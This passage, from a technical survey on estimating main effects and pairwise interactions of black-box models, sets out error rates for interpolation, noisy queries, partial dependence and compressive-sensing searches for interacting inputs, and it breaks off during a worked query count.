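The number 3 in the results of Tyagi and colleagues comes from their search for active inputs and interacting pairs. They estimate how f changes in a direction v from

(f(x + μv) − f(x − μv))/(2μ).

The second-order terms cancel in this difference, and a bound on the third derivatives keeps the remaining error to order μ². Their estimate of second derivatives also needs this bound, but the fitting step does not. The fitting step's rates hold for every m as long as the rule reproduces polynomials of degree m − 1.

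An analyst can use the cubic rule without knowing m. The error is of order h² for a C² function, h³ for a C³ function and h⁴ for a C⁴ function. It stays at order h⁴ for smoother functions, and a faster rate requires higher-degree splines.

At the other extreme, the components need not have any derivatives. Tyagi and Vybiral assume only that they are Hölder smooth, meaning that

|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖^α

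for some α between 0 and 1. The analyst can then use the answer at the nearest query point. No point on a line is further than h/2 from a query, so the error is at most L(h/2)^α, of order n^(-α). On a plane the largest distance is h/√2 and the order is n^(-α/2). These rates can be very slow. The function √|x| satisfies the condition with L = 1 and α = 1/2, and for functions with these constants the bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only with 10,001 queries on a line or about 200 million on a plane.

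**The size of the derivatives.** The rates describe the error once n is large, and how large depends on B. If the analyst queries sin(10πx) instead of sin(πx) at 21 evenly spaced points, every answer is zero, so the fitted curve is zero and its error is 1. The second derivative is a hundred times larger, so the analyst needs 201 points to guarantee the error of 0.012 that 21 points gave for sin(πx). On a plane, the number of queries rises from 441 to about 40,000.

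Increasing m does not always help. The mth derivative of sin(10πx) reaches (10π)^m, and the error bound contains this factor times h^m, so a larger m improves the bound only if the spacing h is already fine enough to resolve the oscillations.

When an input has several partners, its surface can have especially large derivatives because it contains every pair component at once. If every third-order partial derivative of φ_jk is at most B in absolute value, the third derivative of φ_jk(x, x) can still reach 8B, since both arguments change together. Twenty such pairs can contribute 160B. Estimating a main effect may therefore require a finer grid than estimating any pair, even though the exponent is the same.

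### Mixed derivatives and sparse grids

For a surface, C^m smoothness bounds the partial derivatives up to total order m. A stronger assumption also bounds the mixed derivative of order m in each input, 2m in total. Under this assumption, recovering a function of two inputs to a given error takes only logarithmic factors more queries than recovering a function of one.

The method that achieves this is called a sparse grid. With m = 2 and straight-line interpolation, we refine the grid by repeatedly halving the spacing. In one input, the kth halving changes the interpolant by an amount of order 4^(-k). In two inputs, the correction for the kth halving in one input and the lth in the other has order 4^(-(k+l)), because the bound on the mixed derivative lets the factors 4^(-k) and 4^(-l) multiply. Computing this correction takes on the order of 2^(k+l) new points.

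A full grid includes all corrections with k and l up to some level K. Most of its points are used for corrections where k and l are both large, which are tiny. A sparse grid keeps only the corrections with k + l ≤ K. It needs about K·2^K points instead of 4^K, and the omitted corrections add up to order K·4^(-K). With n queries, its error is of order n^(-2)(log n)³, compared with n^(-1) for the full grid. For K = 10, the full grid has 1,050,625 points and the sparse grid has 8,193. The sparse grid's error bound is larger only by a factor proportional to K.

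The lower bound for pairs still holds, but its bumps no longer satisfy the assumption. A bump in a cell of side h must now have height of order h^(2m) to keep the mixed derivative small. Since h² is about 1/n, the height is of order n^(-m), which is the rate for one input.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the direction the function varies in. The interaction x3(x4² − 1/3) in the running example has small mixed derivatives. But sin(w(x_j + x_k)) varies along the diagonal, and its mixed derivative of order m in each variable reaches w^(2m), whereas its derivatives of total order m reach only w^m. For large w, a sparse grid therefore needs many more points before its better rate helps.

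Cho and Liu (2026), in *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space*, obtain a similar result for noisy data. They assume that the inputs are independent and uniform and that each component satisfies a mixed smoothness condition of order m. They fit all components at once by penalised least squares. The error of a main effect, in a norm based on the mean square, is of order n^(-m/(2m+1)), and a pairwise interaction adds only a factor of √(log n). With m = 2, both errors fall as n^(-2/5), apart from that logarithmic factor. Without mixed smoothness, Stone's rate for a two-input component would be n^(-1/3).

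### Inputs with different smoothness

A pair component can also be rough in one input and smooth in the other. Suppose n_j points in x_j give an error of order 1/n_j, and n_k points in x_k give an error of order 1/n_k³. With 10,000 queries, a 100 by 100 grid has an error of about 0.01, almost all of it from x_j. A grid with 1,000 points in x_j and 10 in x_k has an error of about 0.001 from each input. In general, with n queries and smoothness s_j and s_k, the best grid has an error of order n^(-1/(1/s_j + 1/s_k)), while a square grid has an error of order n^(-min(s_j, s_k)/2).

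To use this, the analyst has to know how smooth each component is in each input. Bartel and Schröter (2025), in *Learning and Leveraging Anisotropy Parameters in ANOVA Approximation*, estimate this from samples of periodic functions. They first fit a sum of sine and cosine waves, with a separate range of frequencies for each component and input. Then they measure how quickly the fitted coefficients shrink as the frequency in one input rises. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the smoothness. At high frequencies the coefficients level off because of fitting errors, so Bartel and Schröter leave those frequencies out of the estimate. They then allow more frequencies where the function is rougher, and repeat.

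They tested the method with 100,000 exact answers at random points and measured the mean-square error:

- For a two-input function made of polynomials, one update reduced the error about tenfold.
- For the reciprocal of a weighted sum of sines in five inputs, the first two updates each reduced it about tenfold.
- For a sum of products of splines, the overall improvement was about threefold.

The two-input function is p2(x1) + p4(x2) + p4(x1)p2(x2), where p2 and p4 are polynomials. When repeated periodically, p2 is rough and p4 is smooth, so input 1 has a rough main effect but enters the interaction smoothly. An analyst who measured only the smoothness of that main effect would choose the wrong grid for the pair.

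The method relies on the coefficients shrinking steadily, which Bartel and Schröter call a strong assumption. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because a finite set of answers can't rule out a narrow bump between two queries.

### Which trained models are smooth enough

A neural network with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or softplus, has derivatives of every order. If it also has no higher-order interactions, all the rates above apply, but large weights can make the constants very large. The mth derivative of tanh(wx) grows like w^m, and when w is large the curve is so steep that on a coarse grid it looks the same as a jump. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, straight-line interpolation needs 8 points when w = 1 and 312 when w = 50.

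A ReLU network is built from the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero, so the network is continuous and piecewise linear. If the slope changes by J at a kink midway between two queries a distance h apart, straight-line interpolation is wrong by Jh/4 there. With n queries, the error is of order n^(-1) on a line and n^(-1/2) on a plane. Smoother splines do not improve these rates. No other method can improve them for ReLU networks in general, even with a limit on the slope, because three ReLU units can form a narrow tent between two queries that is zero at both and has a height proportional to h.

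The mean-square error falls faster, because an error of height h on a stretch of width h has a root mean square of order h^(3/2). This matches the smoothness of 3/2 that Bartel and Schröter assign to piecewise linear splines.

Averaging can also remove a kink. The function max(0, x1 + x2) has a kink along a diagonal of the square, but its main effect in x1, (1 + x1)²/4 − 1/3, is smooth. The fitted surface is exact except in the cells that the diagonal crosses. For a fixed x1, these cells take up a fraction of order h of the range of x2, so averaging reduces an error of order h to one of order h², or n^(-1). The kink remains in the pure interaction, where the error is still of order n^(-1/2). If a kink runs parallel to an axis, as in max(0, x1), averaging over the other input does not remove it.

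**Tree ensembles.** A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and returns a constant for each resulting region. Sums of trees, such as random forests and boosted trees, therefore have jumps. Suppose the function jumps by J between two neighbouring queries. At a point strictly between them, the true value may be either the left or the right one, so any estimate is wrong by at least J/2 in one of the two cases. A finer grid shortens the uncertain interval but cannot guarantee a sup-norm error below J/2.

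For these models, the sup norm is a misleading measure of an estimate's quality. On a line with one jump, an estimate that takes the middle value between the two queries on either side of the jump has an average absolute error of Jh/4. With J = 1 and 21 points, that is 0.025, although the largest error is 0.5. The unavoidable error is also smaller when the jumps are small. An ensemble that adds up many small steps may never change by more than 0.02 between neighbouring points of a fine grid, and the unavoidable error is then 0.01.

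The analyst can also locate a jump on a line easily, because they can choose the queries. Querying the midpoint and keeping the half in which the value changes shortens the interval by a factor of about a million in 20 queries. Standard double precision can represent only finitely many inputs, so about 63 such steps are enough to find the exact threshold. This works if the interval contains a single jump. If it contains several, the value at the midpoint may differ from the values at both ends, and the analyst then has to search both halves.

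## Error rates when answers are noisy or other inputs must be averaged over

The error rates so far assume that every answer equals f(x) exactly and that no component of f depends on more than two inputs. Both assumptions often fail for trained models. Noise in the answers slows convergence, and higher-order interactions can make the estimate converge to the wrong function.

Some errors in a model's answers, usually from rounding, stay the same when the analyst repeats the query. If an interface shows probabilities to two decimals, each can be off by up to 0.005. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, can shift a value between 0.5 and 1 by up to about 0.002.

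Other errors vary from one query to the next. A language model that samples its words may answer yes to a question once and no the next time. If f(x) is the probability of a yes, each query returns 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Simulators that use random numbers also give varying answers. Repeating the query helps because the average of the answers approaches f(x). Fixing the random seed makes the answers repeatable but doesn't remove the error.

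### Errors of limited size

Suppose each answer is f(x) + z, where |z| is at most ε and nothing else is known about z. Tyagi and colleagues keep their estimator unchanged in this case. The quasi-interpolant Q is linear, so for a slice u the error of the fit is

Q(u + z) − u = (Qu − u) + Qz.

The term Qu − u is the error with exact answers. The term Qz is at most Λε, where Λ bounds how much Q can enlarge the answers it is given. For C³ components, the error is therefore of order n^(-3) + ε for an input without interactions and n^(-3/2) + ε for the other components, and more queries do not reduce the ε term.

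For the cubic rule, Λ is at most 5/3 on a line and 25/9 on a plane, away from the ends of the interval. Centring multiplies the bound by 2 on a line and 4 on a plane. If answers are rounded to two decimals, rounding adds at most 0.017 to the error for an input without interactions and at most 0.056 for a pair in which both inputs have degree above one. If we set the constants to 1, the part of the error that shrinks as the grid gets finer is already below 0.005 after 6 queries on a line or 36 on a plane, so a much finer grid would improve accuracy only slightly.

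No other method can remove the ε term. Suppose the main effect of input p is either φ_p or φ_p + 2ε sin(πx_p), and every answer lies halfway between the values for the two cases. The answers are then within ε of the true values in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least ε in one of them. Rounding can cause this failure. For example, 0.004 sin(πx) rounds to 0.00 everywhere, so no number of queries would reveal that x has an effect.

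These are worst cases. When f crosses many rounding steps from one end of a slice to the other, the rounding errors change sign often and largely cancel in the averages.

### Independent noise

Independent errors with mean zero cancel when the analyst averages enough of them, but the quasi-interpolant averages very few. At a query point, the cubic rule gives weight 30/36 to the answer there, 4/36 to each neighbour and −1/36 to each point two steps away. If the noise in each answer has standard deviation σ, the noise in the fitted curve at that point has standard deviation 0.85σ. Making more queries on a finer grid doesn't reduce this noise, and it makes the curve more jagged.

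For independent Gaussian noise, Tyagi and colleagues use local polynomial regression instead. To estimate a slice at a point, they fit a polynomial of degree m − 1 by least squares to all the answers within a distance h of the point, then use the polynomial's value there.

The rate follows from the choice of h. Let r be the number of inputs that vary on the slice. The polynomial differs from a C^m slice by an amount of order h^m. The window contains on the order of nh^r answers, so the noise left after averaging is of order σ/√(nh^r). A wider window reduces the noise but makes the polynomial fit worse. The two errors are equal when

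h = (σ²/n)^(1/(2m+r)),

which gives an error of order (σ²/n)^(m/(2m+r)).

The sup-norm error depends on the worst of many windows, so its rate has (log n)/n in place of 1/n. For m = 3 and a fixed noise level, the expected sup-norm error is of order ((log n)/n)^(3/7) for an input without interactions. For pair components and the main effects of inputs of degree above one, Tyagi and colleagues give ((log n)/n)^(3/8). They cite results showing that no method can fit a general curve or surface at a faster rate.

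The table shows how many queries per component it takes to reach an error of 0.001 if we set σ and all other constants to 1 and drop the logarithms.

| Component | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input without interactions | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Interacting pair | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| Main effect of an input of degree above one | 100 | 100,000,000 |

Including the logarithms would raise the noisy counts about twentyfold.

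For an error δ, noisy answers require σ²/δ² times as many queries as exact answers, here a million times. We would expect the same count from a simpler method, which repeats each query on the exact-answer grid σ²/δ² times and averages the answers. Tyagi and Vybiral handle Gaussian noise this way in their search for interactions. Local polynomial regression instead spreads the same number of queries over different points. With ten million queries on a line, h is 0.1 and each window contains on the order of a million answers.

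The noise level therefore matters as much as the exponent. With σ = 0.01, the counts fall to 1,000 and 10,000. For yes-or-no answers, where σ is at most 0.5, they can reach 2.5 million and 25 million.

Older results described either exact answers or a fixed amount of noise, and did not show how one case turns into the other. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, prove a single formula for both. For functions of r inputs with smoothness m, in the sense used here, the best possible expected error is of order

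n^(-m/r) + (σ²/n)^(m/(2m+r))

as long as the second term is below one. Their matching upper bound measures the error by an average over the domain, not by its largest value. It covers Gaussian noise and other independent noise in which large errors are similarly rare, such as the noise in yes-or-no answers.

The two terms are equal when σ is about n^(-m/r), the error with exact answers. Noise has little effect until the number of queries n reaches this point, after which the error falls at the slower rate. For m = 3 and σ = 10^(-6), the change comes at about 100 queries on a line and 10,000 on a plane. An analyst who needs an error of 0.001 can treat answers with this much noise as exact.

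The lower bound of DeVore and colleagues holds for every set of query points, so choosing the points cleverly doesn't improve the rate. The earlier bump argument shows why. If we divide the domain into cells of side h, some cell contains at most about nh^r queries, and a bump of height proportional to h^m can fit inside it. The analyst can't reliably detect the bump if it is smaller than σ/√(nh^r), the noise in the average of those answers. The largest such bump has the height given by the rate above.

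With noisy answers, the error exponent for the main effect of an input with several partners can be improved from 3/8 to 3/7. The exponent 3/8 comes from fitting a surface first, but the analyst wants only the average of that surface. The analyst can instead query a √n by √n grid in x_q and the common value x of the other interacting inputs, then average the √n answers at each value of x_q with a numerical integration rule suited to smooth functions. This reduces the noise from σ to about σ/n^(1/4). Fitting a curve to the √n averages then gives an error of order (σ²/n)^(3/7), apart from a logarithm. The integration error, of order n^(-3/2), is much smaller. This main effect therefore takes only as many noisy queries as that of an input without interactions, whereas with exact answers it takes as many as a pair.

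### False components from higher-order interactions

Noise makes the estimate converge more slowly, but the estimate still converges to the right function unless f has components with three or more inputs.

Consider f(x) = x1x2x3 again. Its main effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and so are its slices through the centre of the cube. But if the analyst moves the anchor to 1/2, the plane of x1 and x2 shows

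f(x1, x2, 1/2) = x1x2/2.

This function averages to zero over either input, so centring leaves it unchanged and the analyst reports a pairwise interaction that does not exist. The planes for the other two pairs give x1x3/2 and x2x3/2. The sum of these three false interactions has a mean-square error of 13/108 as an approximation to f, compared with 4/108 for an estimate of zero.

The same happens for any function. Suppose the other inputs are fixed at values a_k. After the analyst removes all functions of a single input from the slice, what remains is

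f_ij(x_i, x_j) + Σ_k f_ijk(x_i, x_j, a_k) + …,

where the dots stand for components with four or more inputs that include both i and j. With a_k fixed, each extra term is itself a pure interaction between i and j. Nothing on the plane distinguishes it from f_ij. More queries reduce the fitting error, but the estimate converges to this sum instead of f_ij. For x1x2x3 with the anchor at 1/2, the sup-norm error of each pairwise interaction approaches 1/2.

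Engineers who build fast approximations of simulators also work with slices. *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023) notes that slice-based components lack the statistical meaning of averaged ones but are attractive because they take little computation. If the aim is only to predict f, a good anchor may be enough. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) explains that the full anchored decomposition is exact for any anchor, but the accuracy of its low-order terms depends on the anchor. It describes two recommended anchors, the mean of the inputs and a point where the output is close to its mean.

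An anchor where the function equals its mean does not guarantee correct interactions, and neither does an anchor at the mean of the inputs. The functions x1x2x3 and x1x2(x3² − 1/3) each have only a three-input component, so their pairwise interactions are zero. At the anchor (0, 1/2, 1/2), x1x2x3 equals its mean of zero, but on the plane of x1 and x2 through that anchor it equals x1x2/2. On the plane of x1 and x2 through the mean of the inputs, x1x2(x3² − 1/3) equals −x1x2/3.

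Some prediction problems seem to need higher-order interactions. Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, compared methods on seven datasets. Two of the methods, a neural additive model and a smoothing-spline model, could use only main effects and pairs, while the paper's own method had no such limit. On Servo, a small regression dataset, the two pairwise methods had typical prediction errors of 0.80 and 0.82, against 0.32 for the paper's method. On Madelon, an artificial classification dataset with 500 inputs, the pairwise methods had areas under the ROC curve of 0.64 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The paper's method scored 0.87, and the largest component it found there had three inputs.

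On the other five datasets the differences were much smaller, and on one of them the neural additive model did best. The methods differ in more than their limit on interactions, so the comparison is only indirect evidence. But it is a reason not to assume that a trained model has only main effects and pairwise interactions.

### Averaging over the other inputs

The extra terms disappear if the analyst averages over the values a_k instead of fixing them. A slice through a randomly chosen anchor contains f_ijk(x_i, x_j, a_k), which averages to zero over a_k. Averaging f over the inputs outside a set V gives P_V f from the definition of the functional ANOVA. In machine learning, P_V f is called the partial dependence function of V.

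To estimate partial dependence, the analyst chooses a grid for the one or two inputs of interest and draws N settings of all the other inputs. At each grid point, the analyst queries f with every setting and averages the N answers. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves that for a bounded model this average converges to the true partial dependence as N grows. The analyst then fits a curve or surface to the averages and centres it to get the main effect or pure interaction.

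For the function x1x2x3, the estimated interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is x1x2 times the average of N random values of x3. At a corner of the square, this estimate has a typical size of 0.58/√N, or 0.058 with 100 draws. The anchor at 1/2 gives a false interaction of size 0.5 at the same corner.

**The rate.** Suppose the analyst has n queries and divides them between g grid points and N draws, so that n = gN. For r inputs of interest, the grid spacing is of order g^(-1/r), and interpolation between the grid points adds an error of order g^(-m/r). The random draws add an error of order N^(-1/2). The total is of order

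g^(-m/r) + N^(-1/2).

The two terms are equal when N = g^(2m/r). Then n = g^((2m+r)/r), and the error is of order

n^(-m/(2m+r)).

For m = 3, the exponent is 3/7 for a main effect and 3/8 for a pair, the same as under Gaussian noise, because the randomly drawn inputs change the answer at a fixed grid point just as noise would. With the constants set to 1, an error of 0.001 again takes 10 grid points for a main effect or 100 for a pair, with a million draws at each point.

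The exponent does not depend on the number of other inputs, because the error of an average over random draws falls as N^(-1/2) in any dimension. Unlike partial dependence, the slice method assumes there are no higher-order interactions, but it needs far fewer queries.

The draws should be the same at every grid point. Components that do not contain the input of interest then add the same constant everywhere, and centring removes it. In the running example x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4², even a single draw gives the main effect of input 1 exactly. With separate draws at each grid point, the other components would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.52/√N. For input 3, which interacts with inputs 2 and 4, some error remains even when the draws are the same. The estimated slope is the average of x2 + x4² over the draws. With 100 draws, this average typically differs from the true slope of 1/3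 by 0.065.

Partial dependence makes the individual components correct, but their sum still lacks the higher-order part of f. The method also combines each grid value with every draw. If the inputs depend on each other, some of these combinations may never occur in practice. Accumulated local effects were designed to avoid this problem.

### Faster ways to average

The exponents 3/7 and 3/8 can be improved when answers are exact, because repeating all N draws at every grid point wastes queries. If f changes smoothly with the inputs of interest, each draw gives almost the same answer at neighbouring grid points.

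A multilevel method first estimates the averages on a coarse grid, using many draws. It then halves the spacing and, at each new point, estimates only the difference between f and its interpolation from the coarser grid, with the other inputs set to the same values for both. These differences are small, so few draws are enough. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) credits Heinrich with developing this approach for averages that depend on a parameter, and notes that it saves many queries when the function is smooth in that parameter.

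For m = 3, each halving of the spacing reduces the differences about eightfold, so averaging them to the same accuracy takes a sixty-fourth as many draws. The number of grid points doubles on a line and quadruples on a plane, so each finer grid needs about a thirty-second as many queries as the previous one on a line and a sixteenth as many on a plane. Most of the queries therefore go to the coarsest grid, and the total error is of order n^(-1/2). With constants set to 1, an error of 0.001 takes about a million queries, instead of ten million for a main effect and a hundred million for a pair.

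This does not contradict the lower bound for noisy answers, because the method needs differences between neighbouring answers to be small, and independent noise would keep them large.

If f is smooth in all its inputs, the exponent can be higher still. Heinrich gives the best possible order for any method that uses random queries. For smoothness m, with r inputs kept and k averaged over, the expected sup-norm error is of order

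n^(-(m+k/2)/(r+k)) √(log n)

when m is greater than r/2. Without random queries, the best order is n^(-m/(r+k)). The table compares the exponents for m = 3, leaving out the logarithm.

| Inputs in total | Inputs kept | Grid with N draws | Best with random queries | Best without random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.525 | 0.03 |
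| 100 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Random queries are essential when there are many other inputs, because without them the exponent for a hundred inputs is close to zero. Random queries keep the exponent above 1/2, but the advantage over the multilevel method becomes small. This exponent is also impractical to reach, because Heinrich's algorithm starts with a coarse grid over all the inputs. Even with only two values per input, a grid over a hundred inputs has about 10^30 points.

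### Rates from randomly drawn data

Sometimes the analyst has only a fixed set of inputs and noisy outputs. For this case, Park and colleagues prove error rates for a method that represents each component as a sum of small decision trees.

Each tree is a product of step functions, one for each input. A step function equals 1 below a threshold and a negative constant above it, chosen so that the function averages to zero over the data. If a quarter of the data lies below the threshold, for example, the value above it is −1/3. A tree for inputs 3 and 4 therefore averages to zero over either input and contributes only to their pure interaction. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution over the number of trees, their inputs and their thresholds, and updates it with the data.

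Let α be the smoothness of the components, in the Hölder sense and at most 1, and let D be the largest number of inputs in any true component. Park and colleagues show that the updated distribution concentrates around the true function at the rate

n^(-α/(2α+D)) √(log n).

The same rate provably holds for each component separately. The error is a root mean square over the data points, and the number of inputs stays fixed as n grows.

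With α = 1 and only main effects and pairs, the rate is n^(-1/4), ignoring the logarithm. Local polynomial regression at chosen points has the same exponent for a pair with m = 1. So when answers are noisy, choosing the points does not improve the exponent for pairs, as Stone's earlier rates for random samples also suggest.

The theorem guarantees main effects only the same rate as the component with the most inputs, so a single three-input component lowers the guaranteed exponent for every main effect to 1/5. With m = 1, partial dependence estimates a main effect at the faster rate n^(-1/3), however many inputs the other components have. The theorem's rate also doesn't improve when smoothness exceeds 1. For a C³ pair component, an error of 0.01 takes about 10^8 observations at the rate n^(-1/4) and about 215,000 at the rate n^(-3/8), with constants set to 1 and logarithms dropped.

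The data must also cover the whole domain. The theorem for single components requires the joint density of the inputs to stay within constant factors of the density they would have if they were independent. This condition fails if two inputs always rise and fall together in the data, because some combinations of their values never appear. An analyst with query access can still query the black box at those combinations.

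## Finding the active inputs and interacting pairs

The estimator needs a list of the active inputs and interacting pairs, which an analyst with a new black box rarely has. With d inputs, d(d − 1)/2 pairs could interact, which is 124,750 pairs for 500 inputs. If only a few do, testing each pair separately uses almost all the queries on pairs that don't interact. Tyagi and colleagues test many pairs at once by moving all the inputs together in random directions and then working out which inputs caused the changes in f.

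### Interactions in the second derivatives

Write ∂_j f for the derivative of f with respect to x_j. Taking this derivative removes every component that does not contain x_j. Differentiating the result with respect to x_k removes every component that does not contain x_k. If f has no components with three or more inputs, then

∂_j∂_k f = ∂_j∂_k φ_jk

for an interacting pair, and ∂_j∂_k f = 0 for every other pair. Conversely, if ∂_j∂_k f is zero everywhere, φ_jk is a function of x_j plus a function of x_k, so the two inputs do not interact.

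The Hessian is the d by d table of all second derivatives. For the running example f(x) = x1² + x2x3 + (1 + x3)x4², it is

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2x4 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 2x4 | 2(1 + x3) |

The non-zero off-diagonal entries of the Hessian mark the interacting pairs, (2,3) and (3,4). The diagonal entries only describe curvature in a single input. The entry 2x4 is zero wherever x4 is zero, including at the centre of the cube, so the analyst has to check the Hessian at several points.

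Let k be the number of active inputs and ρ_m the largest degree of any input. The Hessian then has at most k non-zero rows, with at most ρ_m + 1 non-zero entries in each. For d = 500, k = 5 and ρ_m = 2, at most 15 of its 250,000 entries are non-zero. This sparsity makes it possible to search with few queries.

The rule marks pairs correctly only if there are no higher-order interactions. For f = x1x2x3, the derivative ∂_1∂_2 f is x3, so a search based on the Hessian lists all three pairs even though none has a pairwise interaction. The estimator then returns the false main effects described earlier.

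### A gradient from a few random directions

Algorithm 3, the main search procedure of Tyagi and colleagues, first estimates the gradient, the list of the d first derivatives at a point x. Changing one input at a time would take at least d + 1 queries. But only k of the derivatives can be non-zero, and the analyst can use this to make fewer queries without knowing which ones they are.

Choose a direction v whose entries are all +1/√m_v or −1/√m_v at random, where m_v is the number of directions to be used. Two queries, at x + μv and x − μv, give the central difference introduced earlier, which equals

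Σ_i v_i ∂_i f(x)

up to an error of order μ². Each direction therefore supplies one linear equation for the gradient. With 129 directions and 500 inputs, there are 129 equations for 500 unknowns, and infinitely many vectors satisfy them.

Only one of these vectors is sparse. With enough random directions, the equations very probably have the restricted isometry property, which means that they nearly preserve the length of every vector with few non-zero entries. If two vectors with at most k non-zero entries each satisfied the same equations, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the equations would map it to zero. Since the equations nearly preserve its length, the difference must be zero, so the two vectors are the same.

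Tyagi and colleagues estimate this vector by ℓ1 minimization. Among all vectors that satisfy the equations, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in the number of unknowns, whereas trying every possible set of five non-zero positions would mean checking about 250 billion sets. Results from compressive sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, guarantee that the solution is close to the true gradient if the errors in the equations are small. The number of directions has to be of order k log(d/k), which grows only logarithmically with d.

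**Inputs with at most one partner.** If no input interacts with more than one other, the analyst first estimates the gradient at many points and lists as active every input whose derivative is large somewhere. To find the partner of an active input i, the analyst moves all the other active inputs together and checks whether ∂_i f changes. If it does, moving only half of them shows which half contains the partner, and repeated halving finds it. With 16 candidates, this takes four halvings at two queries each. The whole search takes O(k(log d)²) exact queries.

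This shortcut can fail when an input interacts with several others. For x1x2 − x1x3, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2 − x3. Changing x2 and x3 by the same amount leaves this derivative unchanged, so the test would miss both interactions. Algorithm 3 therefore finds the interacting pairs first and the remaining active inputs afterwards.

### From gradients to rows of the Hessian

To find second derivatives, the analyst compares gradients at two nearby points. For a second random direction v′ and a step μ_1,

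(∇f(x + μ_1v′) − ∇f(x))/μ_1 = ∇²f(x)v′ + an error of order μ_1,

where ∇f is the gradient and ∇²f the Hessian. The jth entry of this difference combines the entries in row j of the Hessian, each multiplied by the matching entry of v′. In the running example, entry 3 is approximately v′_2 + 2x4v′_4. A second direction gives another combination of the same two unknowns, 1 and 2x4.

Each row has at most ρ_m + 1 non-zero entries, so ℓ1 minimization can recover it from a number m_v′ of directions of order ρ_m log(d/ρ_m). The same gradients provide the equations for all d rows, so the analyst does not need separate queries for each row. At each base point x, the method estimates m_v′ + 1 gradients, one at x and one for each direction v′. Each gradient takes 2m_v queries, so one Hessian takes

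2m_v(m_v′ + 1)

queries. This is of order kρ_m(log d)².

The error in the Hessian depends on both step sizes, μ and μ_1. Each gradient has an error of order μ², which becomes an error of order μ²/μ_1 in the Hessian after division by μ_1. The second step adds an error of order μ_1. With exact answers and exact arithmetic, the analyst can make both errors as small as necessary by choosing a small enough μ_1 and a μ no larger than μ_1.

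### Base points that cover every pair

An interaction can be undetectable at one point and strong at another, so the base points must include a fine grid of values for every pair of inputs. Giving each pair its own grid would require querying all d(d − 1)/2 pairs separately, which the method is meant to avoid.

Tyagi and colleagues use the same base points for all pairs. A hash function assigns each input to group 1 or group 2. All inputs in group 1 take the value c1 and all inputs in group 2 take the value c2, where c1 and c2 each run over 2m_x + 1 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. For every pair (j, k) that the hash function puts in different groups, these (2m_x + 1)² points form a complete grid over [−1, 1]² in x_j and x_k. The other inputs' values do not matter, because ∂_j∂_k f depends only on x_j and x_k.

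One rule leaves many pairs in the same group, so the analyst needs a family of rules that separates every pair at least once. A simple family numbers the inputs from 0 to d − 1 in binary, then groups them by their first digit in the first rule, their second digit in the second rule, and so on. Any two inputs differ in at least one digit, so nine rules separate every pair among 500 inputs. Tyagi and colleagues choose the rules at random instead, which also takes on the order of log d rules.

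At every base point, the analyst estimates the Hessian and adds to the list each pair whose off-diagonal entry exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If every true interaction exceeds D_2 somewhere on the grid and every estimate has an error below D_2/2, a threshold of D_2/2 selects exactly the right pairs.

To find the active inputs without interactions, the analyst then sets every input in the selected pairs to zero. This reduces f to a sum of one-input functions, so each component of its gradient is the derivative of one of these functions. The analyst evaluates the gradient at a few points on the diagonal, where all the remaining inputs share one value, to find which inputs have a non-zero derivative.

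The total is the cost of one Hessian multiplied by the number of base points. Algorithm 3 therefore takes

O(kρ_m(log d)³)

exact queries, with a constant that depends on how fine the grid must be. The method succeeds with high probability rather than with certainty, because an unlucky set of random directions or rules can miss a pair.

For comparison, when a function can depend on k unknown inputs in any way, with interactions of any order, the algorithms that exactly identify those inputs need a number of queries exponential in k, according to Tyagi and colleagues.

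### The whole Hessian at once

Algorithm 4 estimates all entries of the Hessian together, without estimating gradients first. It uses the second difference

(f(x + 2μv) + f(x − 2μv) − 2f(x))/(4μ²),

which equals Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j ∂_i∂_j f(x) up to an error of order μ. The products v_iv_j are known, so this is one linear equation for all the entries. The Hessian has at most k(ρ_m + 1) non-zero entries, and ℓ1 minimization can recover them from a number of directions of order kρ_m log(d²/(kρ_m)).

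Algorithm 4 sets each entry of the direction v to zero with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives it a random sign and a fixed size, so the squares v_i² vary from one direction to the next. Random signs alone no longer work, because if every v_i were +1 or −1, every v_i² would be 1. The diagonal entries would then appear in each equation only as a sum, and no number of equations could separate them.

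Algorithm 4 uses the same base points as Algorithm 3 but takes O(kρ_m(log d)²) exact queries, fewer by a factor of log d. The computation is harder because the linear program has on the order of d² unknowns. With 500 inputs, it has about 125,000 unknowns even after using the symmetry of the Hessian, whereas Algorithm 3 solves many programs with 500 unknowns each. Tyagi and colleagues left Algorithm 4 out of their simulations because standard solvers would have been too slow at the dimensions they wanted to test.

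### A worked count

The notation O(·) hides constants, and these are large enough to matter for a few hundred inputs. One of the test functions of Tyagi and colleagues is

2x1 − 3x2² + 4x3x4 − 5x4x5,

which has k = 5 active inputs and ρ_m = 2. They chose the number of directions as 5.6k log(d/k) for gradients and 5.6ρ_m log(d/ρ_m) for rows of the Hessian, because identification became reliable in their simulations at about 5.6. All logarithms are natural. With d = 500,

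- each gradient takes 129 directions, or 258 queries
- each Hessian takes 62 further directions, so 63 gradients
- the grid has three values per group, so nine points for each rule
- there are 11 rules, so 99 base points.

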